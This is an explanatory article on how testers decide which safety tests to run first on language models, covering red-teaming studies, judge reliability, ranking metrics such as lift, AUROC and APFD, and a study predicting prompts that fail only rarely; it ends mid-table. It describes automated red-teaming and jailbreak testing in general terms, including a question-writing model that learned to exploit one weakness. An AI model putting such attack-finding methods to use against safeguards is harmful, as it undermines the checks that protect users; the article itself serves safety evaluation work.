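# Using language models to predict where safety failures cluster and to decide what to test first

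## What it means to test the likeliest failures first

Test prioritisation, for a large language model, means predicting which tests the model will fail and running those first. A failure is a response or action that is unacceptable under a stated safety criterion. Developers and outside evaluators look for failures before and after a model's release. They cannot run every possible test, so the order of the tests determines which failures they find before the money or time runs out. They can set that order from experience, with a statistical model, or by having a language model read each candidate test and predict the result.

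Much of this work is called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave unsafely in order to find its failures. People did it by hand at first. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attempts to make an assistant say harmful things. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated this by having one language model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a classifier pick out the offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, which is a base rate (the share of all candidate tests that fail) of 3.7%. Once a model writes the questions, tests are no longer scarce, and the tester has to choose which ones to run repeatedly or give to a human reader.

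### Why an evaluation is always a sample

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. Even with a fixed list of prompts, the number of tests multiplies when the configuration can change. A configuration is the model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places ahead of each conversation), settings, tools and safety filters. For example, testing 1,000 prompts under every combination of ten system prompts and four settings, with five responses each time, produces 200,000 responses.

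The five responses are there because a model's answers vary from run to run. The model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it uses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of this variation arose because refusals and partial help are hard to tell apart. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the average across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on how partial help was classified. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases.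 These models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the answers of much larger models may vary more or less. NAAIMES, a network of government evaluation bodies, warns in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it.

Each prompt therefore has a failure probability, the chance that one response to it, under a fixed configuration, is a failure. A prompt with a failure probability of 0.1 passes a single test nine times in ten, so saying that a prompt passes or fails is a simplification.

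A person or model, called the judge, then decides whether each response is a failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress that the judge differs from the criterion the tester cares about and is often a poor stand-in for it. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared a small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, with a human on 200 responses. The two agreed on 80% of them, and the model caught 76% of the failures the human had marked. A judge can also be inconsistent. Larsen found 154 requests to which one model, run at temperature zero, gave five answers that were identical character for character. The judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests.

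Human judgement costs more. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At that rate, paying crowdworkers with no known expertise for the whole collection would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual red-teaming as slow and expensive enough to limit how often and at what scale people can do it. Even with automatic judging, NAAIMES advises evaluators to check the model judge against human judgements on a representative sample. All of this work uses up part of the budget, meaning the number of tests, responses or hours of review available to the tester.

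According to NAAIMES, it is an open question which items an evaluator with a small budget should run first. Its guidance mainly concerns tests of what models can do and leaves red-teaming out of scope, but red-teaming presents the same difficulty.

### Score, rank, test, compare

In a prioritised test, the tester scores each candidate test by how likely the model is to fail it, sorts the candidates by score, and runs as many from the top as the budget allows. The tester then compares the number of failures with the number found in a random selection of the same size. Without this comparison, the tester can't tell whether the ranking helped. Twenty failures in a hundred tests could come from a good ranking of a fairly safe model, or from a worthless ranking of a model that fails a fifth of all the candidates.

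The comparison is fair only if the scores were final before the results came in. Broadwater and Broadwater fitted their predictor to five responses per prompt and ranked the prompts that had shown no failure in those five. On their main benchmark, they then checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 responses per prompt that they had not used to fit the predictor.

Scores can come from three sources. The first is self-prediction, in which the tester describes a situation to the tested model and asks what it would do. This needs no earlier results, and the model may have information about its own tendencies that an outsider lacks, though experiments must determine whether it can report that information. The second source is a different language model, which works from general knowledge of how such models behave or from examples of past failures in its prompt. The third is a statistical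 predictor, which is fitted to earlier test results and looks for features that failing prompts share. Collecting those results uses part of the testing budget. The predictor itself can be very simple; one baseline in Broadwater and Broadwater's study just ranks prompts by how closely they resemble prompts that have already failed. The second and third sources are external predictors, meaning that the forecast comes from outside the tested model.

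A language model's forecast costs about as much as a short response, so forecasting saves little when a test consists of one response and a cheap automatic judge. The savings become significant when each test requires a hundred responses, a long task with tools, or an hour of an expert's time. Broadwater and Broadwater note that their budget counts only the follow-up responses and excludes the first round of testing, the fitting of the predictor and the judging.

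### A worked example

Suppose for simplicity that each of 1,000 prompts either passes or fails, and that 50 fail, so the base rate is 5%. A predictor ranks all 1,000 by how likely they are to fail, and the tester can run only 100.

| Part of the ranking | Prompts | Failures | Passes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 (tested) | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Remaining 900 (untested) | 900 | 30 | 870 | 3.3% |
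| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |

Lift is the failure rate among the selected tests divided by the base rate, here 20% / 5%, or 4. A random hundred tests would contain five failures on average and rarely more than ten, so finding 20 is well beyond what chance would explain. Recall at a budget is the share of all failures found by running only the top-ranked tests, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Recall equals lift multiplied by the share of candidates tested (4 × 10% = 40%).

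Neither number is very informative without the base rate and the budget. The best possible ranking would put all 50 failures in the top 100, for a lift of 10. If half of all the prompts failed, no ranking could achieve a lift above 2. A lift of 1.9 would then be nearly perfect, but at a base rate of 5% it would leave most failures unfound.

Thirty failures also remain among the untested prompts. A low score makes a failure less likely but does not rule it out, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating a low score as proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that, in red-teaming generally, finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

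The example is artificial because it assumes that someone knows there are 50 failures. Researchers who want to measure recall have to test the bottom of the ranking too, which takes many more responses. Broadwater and Broadwater collected 150 responses to each of 5,694 prompts, or 854,100 responses for each model. A tester who stops after the top hundred knows the yield, 20, but can't estimate the recall without also running a random sample of the remaining tests.

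Counting failures gives them all equal weight, though a tester may care far more about some than others. Ranking tests by risk, the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do, gives a different order. Software testers have measures that reward finding faults early (APFD), and some also weight faults by severity.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

The tester in the example found failures in 20% of the prompts she ran, but the model's true failure rate is 5%. Her figure is higher because she picked prompts that were likely to cause failures. If she had picked her hundred prompts at random, she would have had a fair but rough estimate of the rate (usually between 1% and 9%), but only about five failures to show the developers instead of 20. Choosing tests to find as many failures as possible therefore gives a poor estimate of how often the model fails,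 although statisticians can correct the estimate if they know each test's chance of being selected.

Perez and colleagues trained a question-writing model with a reward for provoking offensive replies from a chatbot. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of its questions succeeded, compared with 3.7% before the training. But 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The success rate was high because the training had taught the model to exploit one weakness repeatedly. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would reply offensively in ordinary use. The 3.7% is also limited, because it describes questions that a language model produced when asked to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and real users ask other things.

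Chouldechova and colleagues state formally that a red-teaming success rate estimates something only once the tester has said which population of prompts it is meant to represent, which responses count as failures, and under what conditions the attacks take place. They observe that red-teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about where a system was weak, and that people increasingly use it to produce numbers for comparing systems. Only the newer use needs a defined population.

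A test can estimate a model's failure rate accurately and still miss many of the prompts that can make it fail, even when nobody has skewed the selection. Broadwater and Broadwater measured an unsafe-response rate of 7.50% for Qwen 2.5 7B with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so five were enough to estimate the rate. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554, so the smaller sample had missed about half of them.

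### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, is a poor measure of a predictor here, though it is the most familiar one. With 50 failures in 1,000 prompts, a predictor that always answers "pass" is 95% accurate but never finds a failure. If the ranking from the example is treated as forecasting "fail" for the top hundred prompts and "pass" for the rest, it raises 80 false alarms and misses 30 failures. Its accuracy is lower, at 89%, even though testing its top hundred finds about four times as many failures as testing a hundred prompts at random.

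AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem by measuring only order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case ranks above a randomly chosen passing one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Larsen used surface features such as average word length to predict which requests would get unstable answers, and reached 0.73. That is clearly better than chance, though instability is not quite the same as failure.

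AUROC covers the whole ranking, whereas a tester with a small budget uses only the top. In the worked example, the AUROC is about 0.66 if the order is random within the top hundred and within the remaining 900. Rearranging the prompts within those two groups can move it anywhere from 0.37 to 0.95 without changing the lift of 4. Two predictors with the same AUROC can therefore differ a good deal in how many failures a tester finds with them on a given budget, so it helps to have both AUROC and lift.

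A predictor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the prompts it gives a 20% chance of failure do fail. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so lift, recall and AUROC stay the same, but a predictor that was calibrated before now forecasts half as many failures as occur. A predictor that gives all 1,000 prompts a 5% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated overall if 50 of them fail, but it doesn't help in choosing which to test first.

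The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Lower is better. In the example, forecasting zero for every prompt gives 0.05, and forecasting 5% for every prompt gives 0.0475. A predictor that assigns 20% to the top hundred and 3.3% to the others, both correct on average, gets 0.045. The improvement looks tiny beside a lift of 4 because, when failures are rare, most of the score comes from prompts that pass under any forecast. A report that gives a Brier score for rare failures should also give the score of the constant base-rate forecast.

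How much calibration matters depends on the decision. A tester needs only a ranking to choose which hundred prompts to run, but she needs calibrated probabilities to judge whether a second hundred would be worth running, or to weigh a likely minor failure against an unlikely grave one. Broadwater and Broadwater use their scores to set priorities and do not present them as calibrated probabilities for individual prompts.

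## How software testers order tests by risk

In software engineering, risk-based testing means ranking the parts of a program by risk (likelihood of failure times harm) and testing the riskiest first. A tester who ranks by likelihood alone can get the order backwards.

Suppose one group of prompts draws rude replies 10% of the time, and the tester rates the harm of a rude reply at 1. Another group asks about medicines and draws replies recommending a dangerous dose 0.5% of the time, which she rates at 100. Multiplying likelihood by harm gives the rudeness prompts a risk of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the medicine prompts a risk of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. The rudeness prompts are 20 times as likely to fail, but the medicine prompts have 5 times the risk, so ordering by risk puts the medicine prompts first. She will find fewer failures in this order, because 200 responses would include about 20 rude replies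 from the rudeness prompts but on average only one dangerous dose from the medicine prompts.

The harm ratings are matters of judgement, but they don't have to be precise here, because the medicine prompts stay ahead as long as a dangerous dose is more than 20 times as bad as a rude reply. The likelihoods are harder to get right. If she estimated them from 100 trial responses per group, she would have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous dose. She would then put the likelihood at zero, which would make the product zero whatever the harm rating.

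### A framework for regulated software

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) applies risk-based testing to language models inside products such as clinical research platforms. The framework sorts failures into six categories and attaches tests to each. Its examples come from an assistant that answers questions about how to use such a platform.

| Risk category | Example failure | Main tests |
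|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Mixing old and current procedures | Questions with answers from experts; checks against source documents |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Clinical commentary from an assistant meant only for product help | Prompts that ought to draw a refusal |
| Privacy and security | Repeating personal identifiers | Fictitious identifiers planted in the data; hidden instructions in documents |
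| Bias and unfairness | Fuller guidance for large academic centres than for small sites | Pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute |
| Instability after changes | Weaker refusals after a switch to a new model version | A fixed set of tests, rerun after every change |
| Adversarial misuse | Jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk the model out of its rules) that succeed | Red-teaming, with successful attacks kept as permanent tests |

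Zhou advises teams to test high-consequence behaviour most heavily, such as guidance that influences clinical work or gives access to sensitive data. Features that only rephrase documentation can start with a lighter set of tests. The amount of testing also depends on the size of the change. A new model provider might call for the full set of tests and fresh red-teaming, while a small prompt edit might need only some of the tests.

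This advice covers the consequences of failures but includes little on how to estimate their likelihood. Zhou acknowledges that the framework sets no metrics or thresholds and that nobody has yet evaluated it empirically across several organisations or uses. It is a sensible checklist of where to look, but there is no evidence so far that teams who follow it find more failures, or more serious ones, than teams who don't.

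### Measuring how early the failures appear

To compare two orderings of the same tests, software engineers use the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests, of which m fail:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the failing tests) / (n × m) + 1/(2n)

If three of ten tests fail, at positions 1, 2 and 5, the positions add up to 8 and APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20, or 0.783. The best possible order has the failures at 1, 2 and 3 and scores 0.85, and the worst has them at 8, 9 and 10 and scores 0.15. A random order averages 0.5. Many papers multiply the score by 100.

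The highest possible APFD depends on how many tests fail. It equals 1 − m/(2n), so a perfect ordering scores close to 1 when failures are rare but only 0.75 when half the tests fail. APFD is a rescaled AUROC, equal to AUROC × (1 − b) + b/2, where b is the base rate. In the example, 19 of the 21 pairs of a failing and a passing test are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.905. With b at 0.3, the formula gives the same APFD of 0.783. APFD therefore has the same weakness as AUROC when a tester has a small budget.

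Plain APFD also ignores severity. A weighted version averages the positions of the failures after weighting each one by its harm. Suppose two of the three failures have a harm of 1 and the other has a harm of 100. The weighted score is 0.557 if the most harmful failure is at position 5 and 0.945 if it is at position 1, while plain APFD is 0.783 in both cases. The neural-network experiments below all count every wrong output equally, so they provide evidence about predicting the likelihood of failure but not about predicting risk.

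### Ranking inputs by uncertainty and by surprise

Most of these experiments use classifiers, networks that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. A failure occurs when the network assigns the wrong class. Test images are plentiful and running the network on them takes little compute, but somebody has to label each image before a tester can tell whether the network got it right. Testers therefore order the inputs so that the ones the network is most likely to get wrong are labelled first.

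A classifier gives every class a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. In *DeepGini* (2019), Feng and colleagues proposed ranking inputs by how widely the probabilities spread. Their Gini score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for three classes scores 0.04, while one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.62 and comes earlier in the test order. The score favours inputs close to the decision boundary, where a small change would make the network predict another class. The idea comes from active learning, a method of choosing which examples to label for training.

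One simpler score is 1 minus the highest probability, which gives 0.02 and 0.5 for the same two images. Another is the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities. Entropy also measures how spread out the probabilities are, but with a different formula.

A tester can also rank inputs by how unusual they are. The standard measure, called surprise, compares the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training examples. In the distance-based version, the tester finds the nearest training example in the class the network has predicted, then divides the distance to that example by the distance from the example to its own nearest neighbour in another class. A high ratio means that the input lies far from the training examples in the predicted class. Calculating surprise requires access to the network's internals and training data, whereas calculating the Gini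 score requires only the output.

### What the experiments found

Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, compared three kinds of score: entropy, surprise, and the variation in the output when they switched off random parts of the network. They tested four classifiers of handwritten digits on images from a different collection than the training set. They also tested two networks that steer a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator by estimating its position and angle relative to the runway's centre line. Those networks give numbers instead of classes, so only the third score applied to them. Their errors counted as failures when they were above a fixed threshold.

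The orderings scored 87.1 to 94.8 for the digit classifiers and 74.9 to 86.2 for the aircraft networks. Byun and colleagues divided each ordering's APFD by that of the ideal ordering, so a perfect order gets 100 and a random one a little over 50. For any one digit classifier, the three kinds of score produced about equally good orderings. The classifier's accuracy made more difference. The orderings scored 92.8 to 94.8 on the most accurate classifier, which got 95.7% of the test images right, and about 88 on the least accurate, which got 72.9% right and so had the most failures to find.

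Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the *DeepGini* experiments on a much larger scale. They compared 39 ways of ordering tests on four datasets, each with an ordinary test set and one that included corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or text with typing errors. They ran the comparison with 100 separately trained models because chance differences in training can change the results. The table gives APFD × 100 on the ordinary test sets.

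| Method | Digits | Clothing | Objects | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 1 minus highest probability | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| Surprise (distance-based) | 92.5 | 76.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Neuron coverage (one version) | 38.6 | 41.3 | 48.6 | 26.5 |

Neuron coverage is based on the idea from software testing that tests are better if they run more of the program's code. It favors tests that activate more of the network's neurons. Here it was mostly no better than a random order and sometimes much worse. The Gini score beat both surprise and coverage, as Feng and colleagues had reported, but it was not significantly better than using the highest probability. On the film reviews the two had to tie, because they always produce the same order when there are only two classes. The simple scores took about a second to order the digit test set, while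 surprise took almost 18 minutes.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It covers 18 settings: four image datasets and two text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version. In the adversarial version, an attack has altered half the inputs to fool the network. The paper's own method, DuFP, finds the training examples closest to each input in the network's internal representation. From these it combines two estimates: how close the runner-up class comes to the predicted one, and how well the training data support the prediction. DuFP ranked first in 14 settings and second in the other four, for an average rank of 1.2 among 23 methods.

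Li and colleagues designed the winning method, DuFP, so their results for the older methods are probably more dependable. Margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8, the Gini score 6.3 and the highest probability 6.7. The more elaborate recent methods ranked between 5.8 and 10.7, and several of them could not run on every dataset. These rankings agree with Weiss and Tonella's results. Surprise did badly, with ranks of 12.6 or worse, but Li and colleagues had converted the surprise scores into a coverage measure before ranking, a step that often worsened the results in Weiss and Tonella's study. On clean data, DuFP beat the Gini score by between 0.5 and 4.9 points of APFD. On the largest dataset, DuFP took up to 19 minutes, while the Gini score took a fraction of a second.

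### Confident errors

The main objection to ranking by uncertainty is that networks can be confidently wrong. If a network gives the wrong class a 99% probability, the input has a Gini score near zero. It is then ranked near the end, among inputs the network classifies correctly, and a tester with a small budget will never reach it. These errors may also matter most, because people and other software are more likely to act on a confident answer. Language models can be overconfident in predicting their own behaviour too.

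How often this happens depends on the test data. Feng and colleagues reported an APFD above 98 for digit images that included adversarial ones. Weiss and Tonella thought this result overstated how well the Gini score works. Many attacks alter an image only until a wrong class barely wins, which leaves the near tie between two classes that the score detects. With corrupted images instead, the APFD fell to 87.8. On Li and colleagues' adversarial sets of clothing, object and house-number images, the Gini score's APFD was between 49.6 and 51.6, no better than a random order. They used a mixture of five attacks, some of which probably kept altering images after the wrong class had won and so produced confident errors. DuFP scored 66.8, 55.6 and 65.8 on the same three sets, which suggests that checking for unusual inputs catches some of these errors but misses many.

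Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, tried to lower the confidence of wrong predictions before ranking predictions. They observed that some features inside a network add almost nothing to its confident correct predictions but can add a lot to its confident errors. To find these features, they took training examples that the network had classified correctly with high confidence, switched off one feature at a time, and measured how far the confidence fell. For each class, they marked the features that made the least difference. At test time, they switched off the features marked for the predicted class, recalculated the probabilities, and computed the Gini score from them.

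Across eight networks on four image datasets, this raised the average APFD from 83.0 to 85.4 on clean data and from 71.2 to 73.6 on corrupted data. The gain was larger at the top of the ranking, where Chen and colleagues report finding about 13.6% more errors than with plain uncertainty scores. But the improvement may not be general. In Li and colleagues' comparison, FAST had an average rank of 8.3, behind the Gini score it was meant to improve, and it beat that score in only 4 of the 18 settings. Jialuo Chen, the first author of *FAST*, also co-wrote the later comparison, so an unfair reimplementation probably doesn't explain the weaker result.

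### Choosing varied tests

A tester can also avoid the problem by ignoring the model's confidence. In adaptive random testing, she picks each new test to be as different as possible from those already run. The method assumes that failures cluster, so tests spread widely over the possible inputs will hit more clusters than tests chosen at random. It also helps her avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly, as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did with the word "invisible".

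Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried this on language models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. The tasks included arithmetic, logical puzzles and sorting news stories by topic. Every input had a known correct answer, and the researchers ran each one several times and used the majority result.

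They compared several ways of measuring the difference between two inputs. The most successful was compression distance. Compression programs save space by finding repetition, so if two texts are alike, compressing them together takes little more room than compressing one of them. If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 130 bytes together, the distance is (130 − 100)/120, or 0.25. If they compressed to 210 bytes together, it would be 0.92.

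Ordering by compression distance raised APFD by an average of 7.24% over a random order, from about 50 to about 53.5 on the 100-point scale. The gain was modest in absolute terms but statistically significant. Results varied widely between tasks. On one that asks where a person ends up after a series of steps and turns, the score rose from 48.3 to 82.6. On 17 of the 46 tasks, the score was lower than with a random order. The difference was less than two points in about half of these, but on one set of logical puzzles the score fell from 49.9 to 35.6. Distances based on meaning, which a separate language model calculated, gave no significant gain overall. They worked well for sorting encyclopedia entries into categories (66.6 against 50.1 for a random order) and very badly for counting objects (26.1 against 50.6). Yoon and colleagues suggest predicting the best distance for each task, but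 there is not yet a way to do this.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a variation that measures distance only from the inputs the model has passed, so the search can return to inputs similar to an earlier failure. This improved the results on 32 of the 46 tasks, by just under 1% on average. It would have little use in ordinary software testing, where similar failures usually come from the same fault and one example is enough to fix it. But they argue that a prompt has no single faulty line to correct, and that several similar failures help a developer see the pattern. A safety tester must also choose between collecting more examples of a known weakness and looking for a new one.

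### From classifiers to free text

The lessons about running experiments are the easiest to apply to a language model that ranks prompts. Weiss and Tonella also used the orderings to choose data for retraining, and some coverage methods did worse at this than random selection. They point out that every method would have looked useful without the random comparison. They also warn that a new method has to beat the simplest alternative. Another finding is that an ordering can look excellent on one kind of test data and useless on another.

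Measures of difference between inputs also work for language models, because they don't depend on the model's output. A tester can apply compression distance to any two prompts, including prompts for a commercial model she can reach only remotely. Surprise is harder to use with such a model, because the developer seldom gives outsiders the training data or access to the model's internals.

These uncertainty scores don't carry over unchanged to language models. Li and colleagues say that DuFP cannot be applied directly to generative systems, because these have no predicted class and their failures are not misclassifications. A language model does assign probabilities to the next word, but high uncertainty there may only mean that a harmless answer can be phrased in many ways. Low uncertainty doesn't show that the answer is safe either. A classifier's confidence is informative because an accurate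 classifier is usually right when it is confident, but a language model can comply with a harmful request as predictably as it refuses one.

A tester could sample several responses to each prompt, have a judge label them safe or unsafe, and compute the Gini score from the shares of the two labels. For a prompt with failure probability p, the score would be 2p(1 − p). It is highest, at 0.5, for a prompt that fails half the time, and zero for a prompt that never fails or always fails. Ranking by this score would therefore put the most reliable failures last. Ranking by the observed failure rate would work better, but measuring that rate requires running the tests the tester hoped to avoid.

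Failure is also harder to define for a language model. A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so each test has one result that APFD can count. A prompt to a language model fails with some probability, so a tester using APFD has to decide how often it must fail to count as a failure. Yoon and colleagues counted an input as passing if at least half of the responses were correct. That rule is reasonable for arithmetic, but it would also pass a prompt that draws dangerous instructions one time in ten.

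## Finding prompts that fail only rarely

A prompt that draws an unsafe response one time in a hundred will usually pass a short test, but if 10,000 people send it, about 100 will get an unsafe response. Testers can find such prompts by running each one many times, but doing that for a whole benchmark requires a very large number of responses. Broadwater and Broadwater asked whether they could use the results of a short test to choose which prompts to test for longer. They took the prompts that had passed all five times and tried to predict which of them would fail at least once in a new run of 150 responses.

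Shallow evaluation means collecting a few responses per prompt, and deep evaluation means collecting many. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), collected three responses to each prompt from each of four models. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, all three responses were acceptable. Most of the failures came from a small group of prompts, several of which failed all three times. Three responses are enough to find prompts that fail this often, but not to distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails occasionally.

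### Why five clean responses prove little

If a prompt fails with probability p and its responses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N responses is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Failure probability p | No failure in 5 responses | At least one failure in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% |
| 5% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Even if a prompt fails 45% of the time, a sample of five responses will contain no failures about once in 20 attempts. Sampling 150 responses per prompt catches nearly every prompt with a failure probability of 5% or more, but misses most of those at 0.1%. Identifying these rarer failures takes far more responses or some form of extrapolation.

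The formula treats responses as independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) calls this a practical approximation, because conditions on the provider's servers may affect many responses at once. If they do, the results are less certain than the formula suggests.

Collecting more responses per prompt reveals more failing prompts without raising the overall failure rate. If 100 prompts each fail 1% of the time, a tester who collects five responses per prompt gets 500 responses, of which about five are unsafe, and these come from about five different prompts. With 150 responses per prompt, she gets 15,000 responses, of which about 150 are unsafe. The failure rate is still 1%, but about 78 of the prompts have now failed at least once.

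This is why the number of failing prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B doubled with deeper testing while its unsafe-response rate stayed near 7.5%. For the second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% in both runs, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. These results correct Broadwater's earlier claim that estimated failure probabilities rise with the number of responses, and that shallow tests therefore systematically understate the risk. A shallow test gives a noisier estimate of the failure rate, but one that isn't too low on average, although it does undercount the prompts that can fail.

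### Training a predictor on the first five responses

The prompts came from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 risky requests. Its risk categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). Broadwater and Broadwater collected five responses to every prompt from each of the two models, at a low temperature of 0.2, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. Qwen had no failures on 4,923 of the prompts, and Gemma had none on 5,610.

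They then described each prompt with 1,059 numbers. Of these, 1,024 form an embedding, a list that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The other 35 measure simple text features such as length, punctuation, readability, misspellings, negations and references to authority.

The predictor was a boosted-tree classifier made of 120 small decision trees. Each tree sorts prompts into groups using a few yes-or-no questions about their numerical features, such as whether a prompt has more than 40 words, and gives each group a score. Boosting builds the trees in sequence and fits each new one to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A prompt's final score combines its scores from all the trees.

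The trees were trained on the judge's verdicts, with five labelled examples per prompt, one for each response. A language model computed the embeddings used to represent the text, but no language model, including Qwen and Gemma, was asked to predict failures. The experiment therefore tests whether earlier failures help to locate later ones. It provides no evidence about whether a language model can predict failures by reading a prompt.

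A predictor can look better than it is if it trains on near-copies of the prompts it has to score. To prevent this, Broadwater and Broadwater divided the benchmark's prompts into five parts without splitting any of its 314 categories, which contain about 18 prompts each. They trained the predictor on four parts, used it to score the fifth, and repeated this until every prompt had a score. No prompt's score depended on its own results or on those of other prompts in its category.

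Finally, they ranked the prompts that had passed all five tries and checked the ranking against the separate deep run. They call a prompt a hidden failure if it passed every try in the shallow run but failed at least once in the deep run.

### What the ranking found

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
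| Prompts in the top tenth | 493 | 561 |
| Hidden failures in the top tenth | 201 (40.8%) | 40 (7.1%) |
| Expected from a random tenth | 79 | 21 |
| Lift (95% interval) | 2.54 (2.30 to 2.81) | 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36) |
| Recall | 25.4% | 18.7% |

The ranking clearly beat random selection on both models. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because Broadwater and Broadwater calculated them with the predictor's scores held fixed and treated prompts from the same category as unrelated.

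Gemma's lift may be lower because there were fewer failures to learn from. Its shallow run contained about 180 unsafe responses from 84 prompts, while Qwen's contained more than 2,100 from 771 prompts. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only two models.

Most hidden failures were outside the top tenth by score (589 of 790 for Qwen and 174 of 214 for Gemma). Qwen prompts below the top tenth were only slightly less likely to be hidden failures than Qwen prompts that had passed five times overall (13.3% of 4,430, compared with 16.0%).

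Testing Qwen's top tenth takes 73,950 responses (493 prompts with 150 responses each) and finds 201 hidden failures, or one for about every 370 responses. A random tenth requires the same number of responses but finds only one hidden failure for about every 940. Finding 201 with randomly chosen prompts would take about 1,250 prompts on average, or 188,000 responses. For Gemma, finding each hidden failure takes about 2,100 responses with the ranking and 3,900 without it.

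### A cheaper way to spend the same responses

The comparison with random selection omits an obvious alternative. In both cases the tester samples 150 responses to each prompt she picks and none to the others. She could instead spread the same 73,950 responses over all 4,923 prompts, about 15 each. Early responses to a prompt are more useful than later ones, because one failure is enough to show that the prompt can fail. A prompt with a 5% failure probability has a 54% chance of failing at least once in 15 responses, so sampling ten times as many would less than double the chance of seeing a failure.

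Broadwater and Broadwater do not report how many hidden failures an even spread would find, but their totals allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.05 and 0.613, the curve's average matches Qwen's failure rate. It predicts that about 805 prompts would fail at least once in five responses and 1,564 in 150, close to the actual 771 and 1,554. It also predicts that spreading responses evenly, with 15 more for each of the 4,923 prompts, would reveal about 325 hidden failures. The ranked tester found 201 with the same number of responses. A similar calculation for Gemma gives about 75 for an even spread, compared with the ranked tester's 40, although the curve fits Gemma's results less well.

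These figures depend on the assumed curve, but the actual ones can be calculated from existing data because the deep run includes 15 responses to every prompt. If the estimate is about right, sampling 150 responses to each prompt in the top tenth is a poor way to find as many failing prompts as possible. The scores would still be informative, given their lift of 2.54. A tester could instead, for example, sample a few more responses to every prompt, add extra ones for high-scoring prompts, and stop sampling a prompt as soon as it fails. Nobody has yet compared such a plan with sampling every prompt equally.

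Concentrating on the top-ranked prompts makes more sense when each prompt takes a lot of work to set up, however many responses are sampled, as when an expert has to build a realistic task. It also suits a tester who wants to know how often particular prompts fail, since 15 responses give only a rough idea. Neither plan replaces active testing, in which the tester chooses tests to estimate the model's overall performance efficiently.

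### Simpler rankings, and what clustering means

Broadwater and Broadwater compared 17 ways of ranking the prompts. The table shows how many hidden failures were in the top tenth of some of these rankings, with the lift in brackets.

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, embedding and text features | 201 (2.54) | 40 (1.87) |
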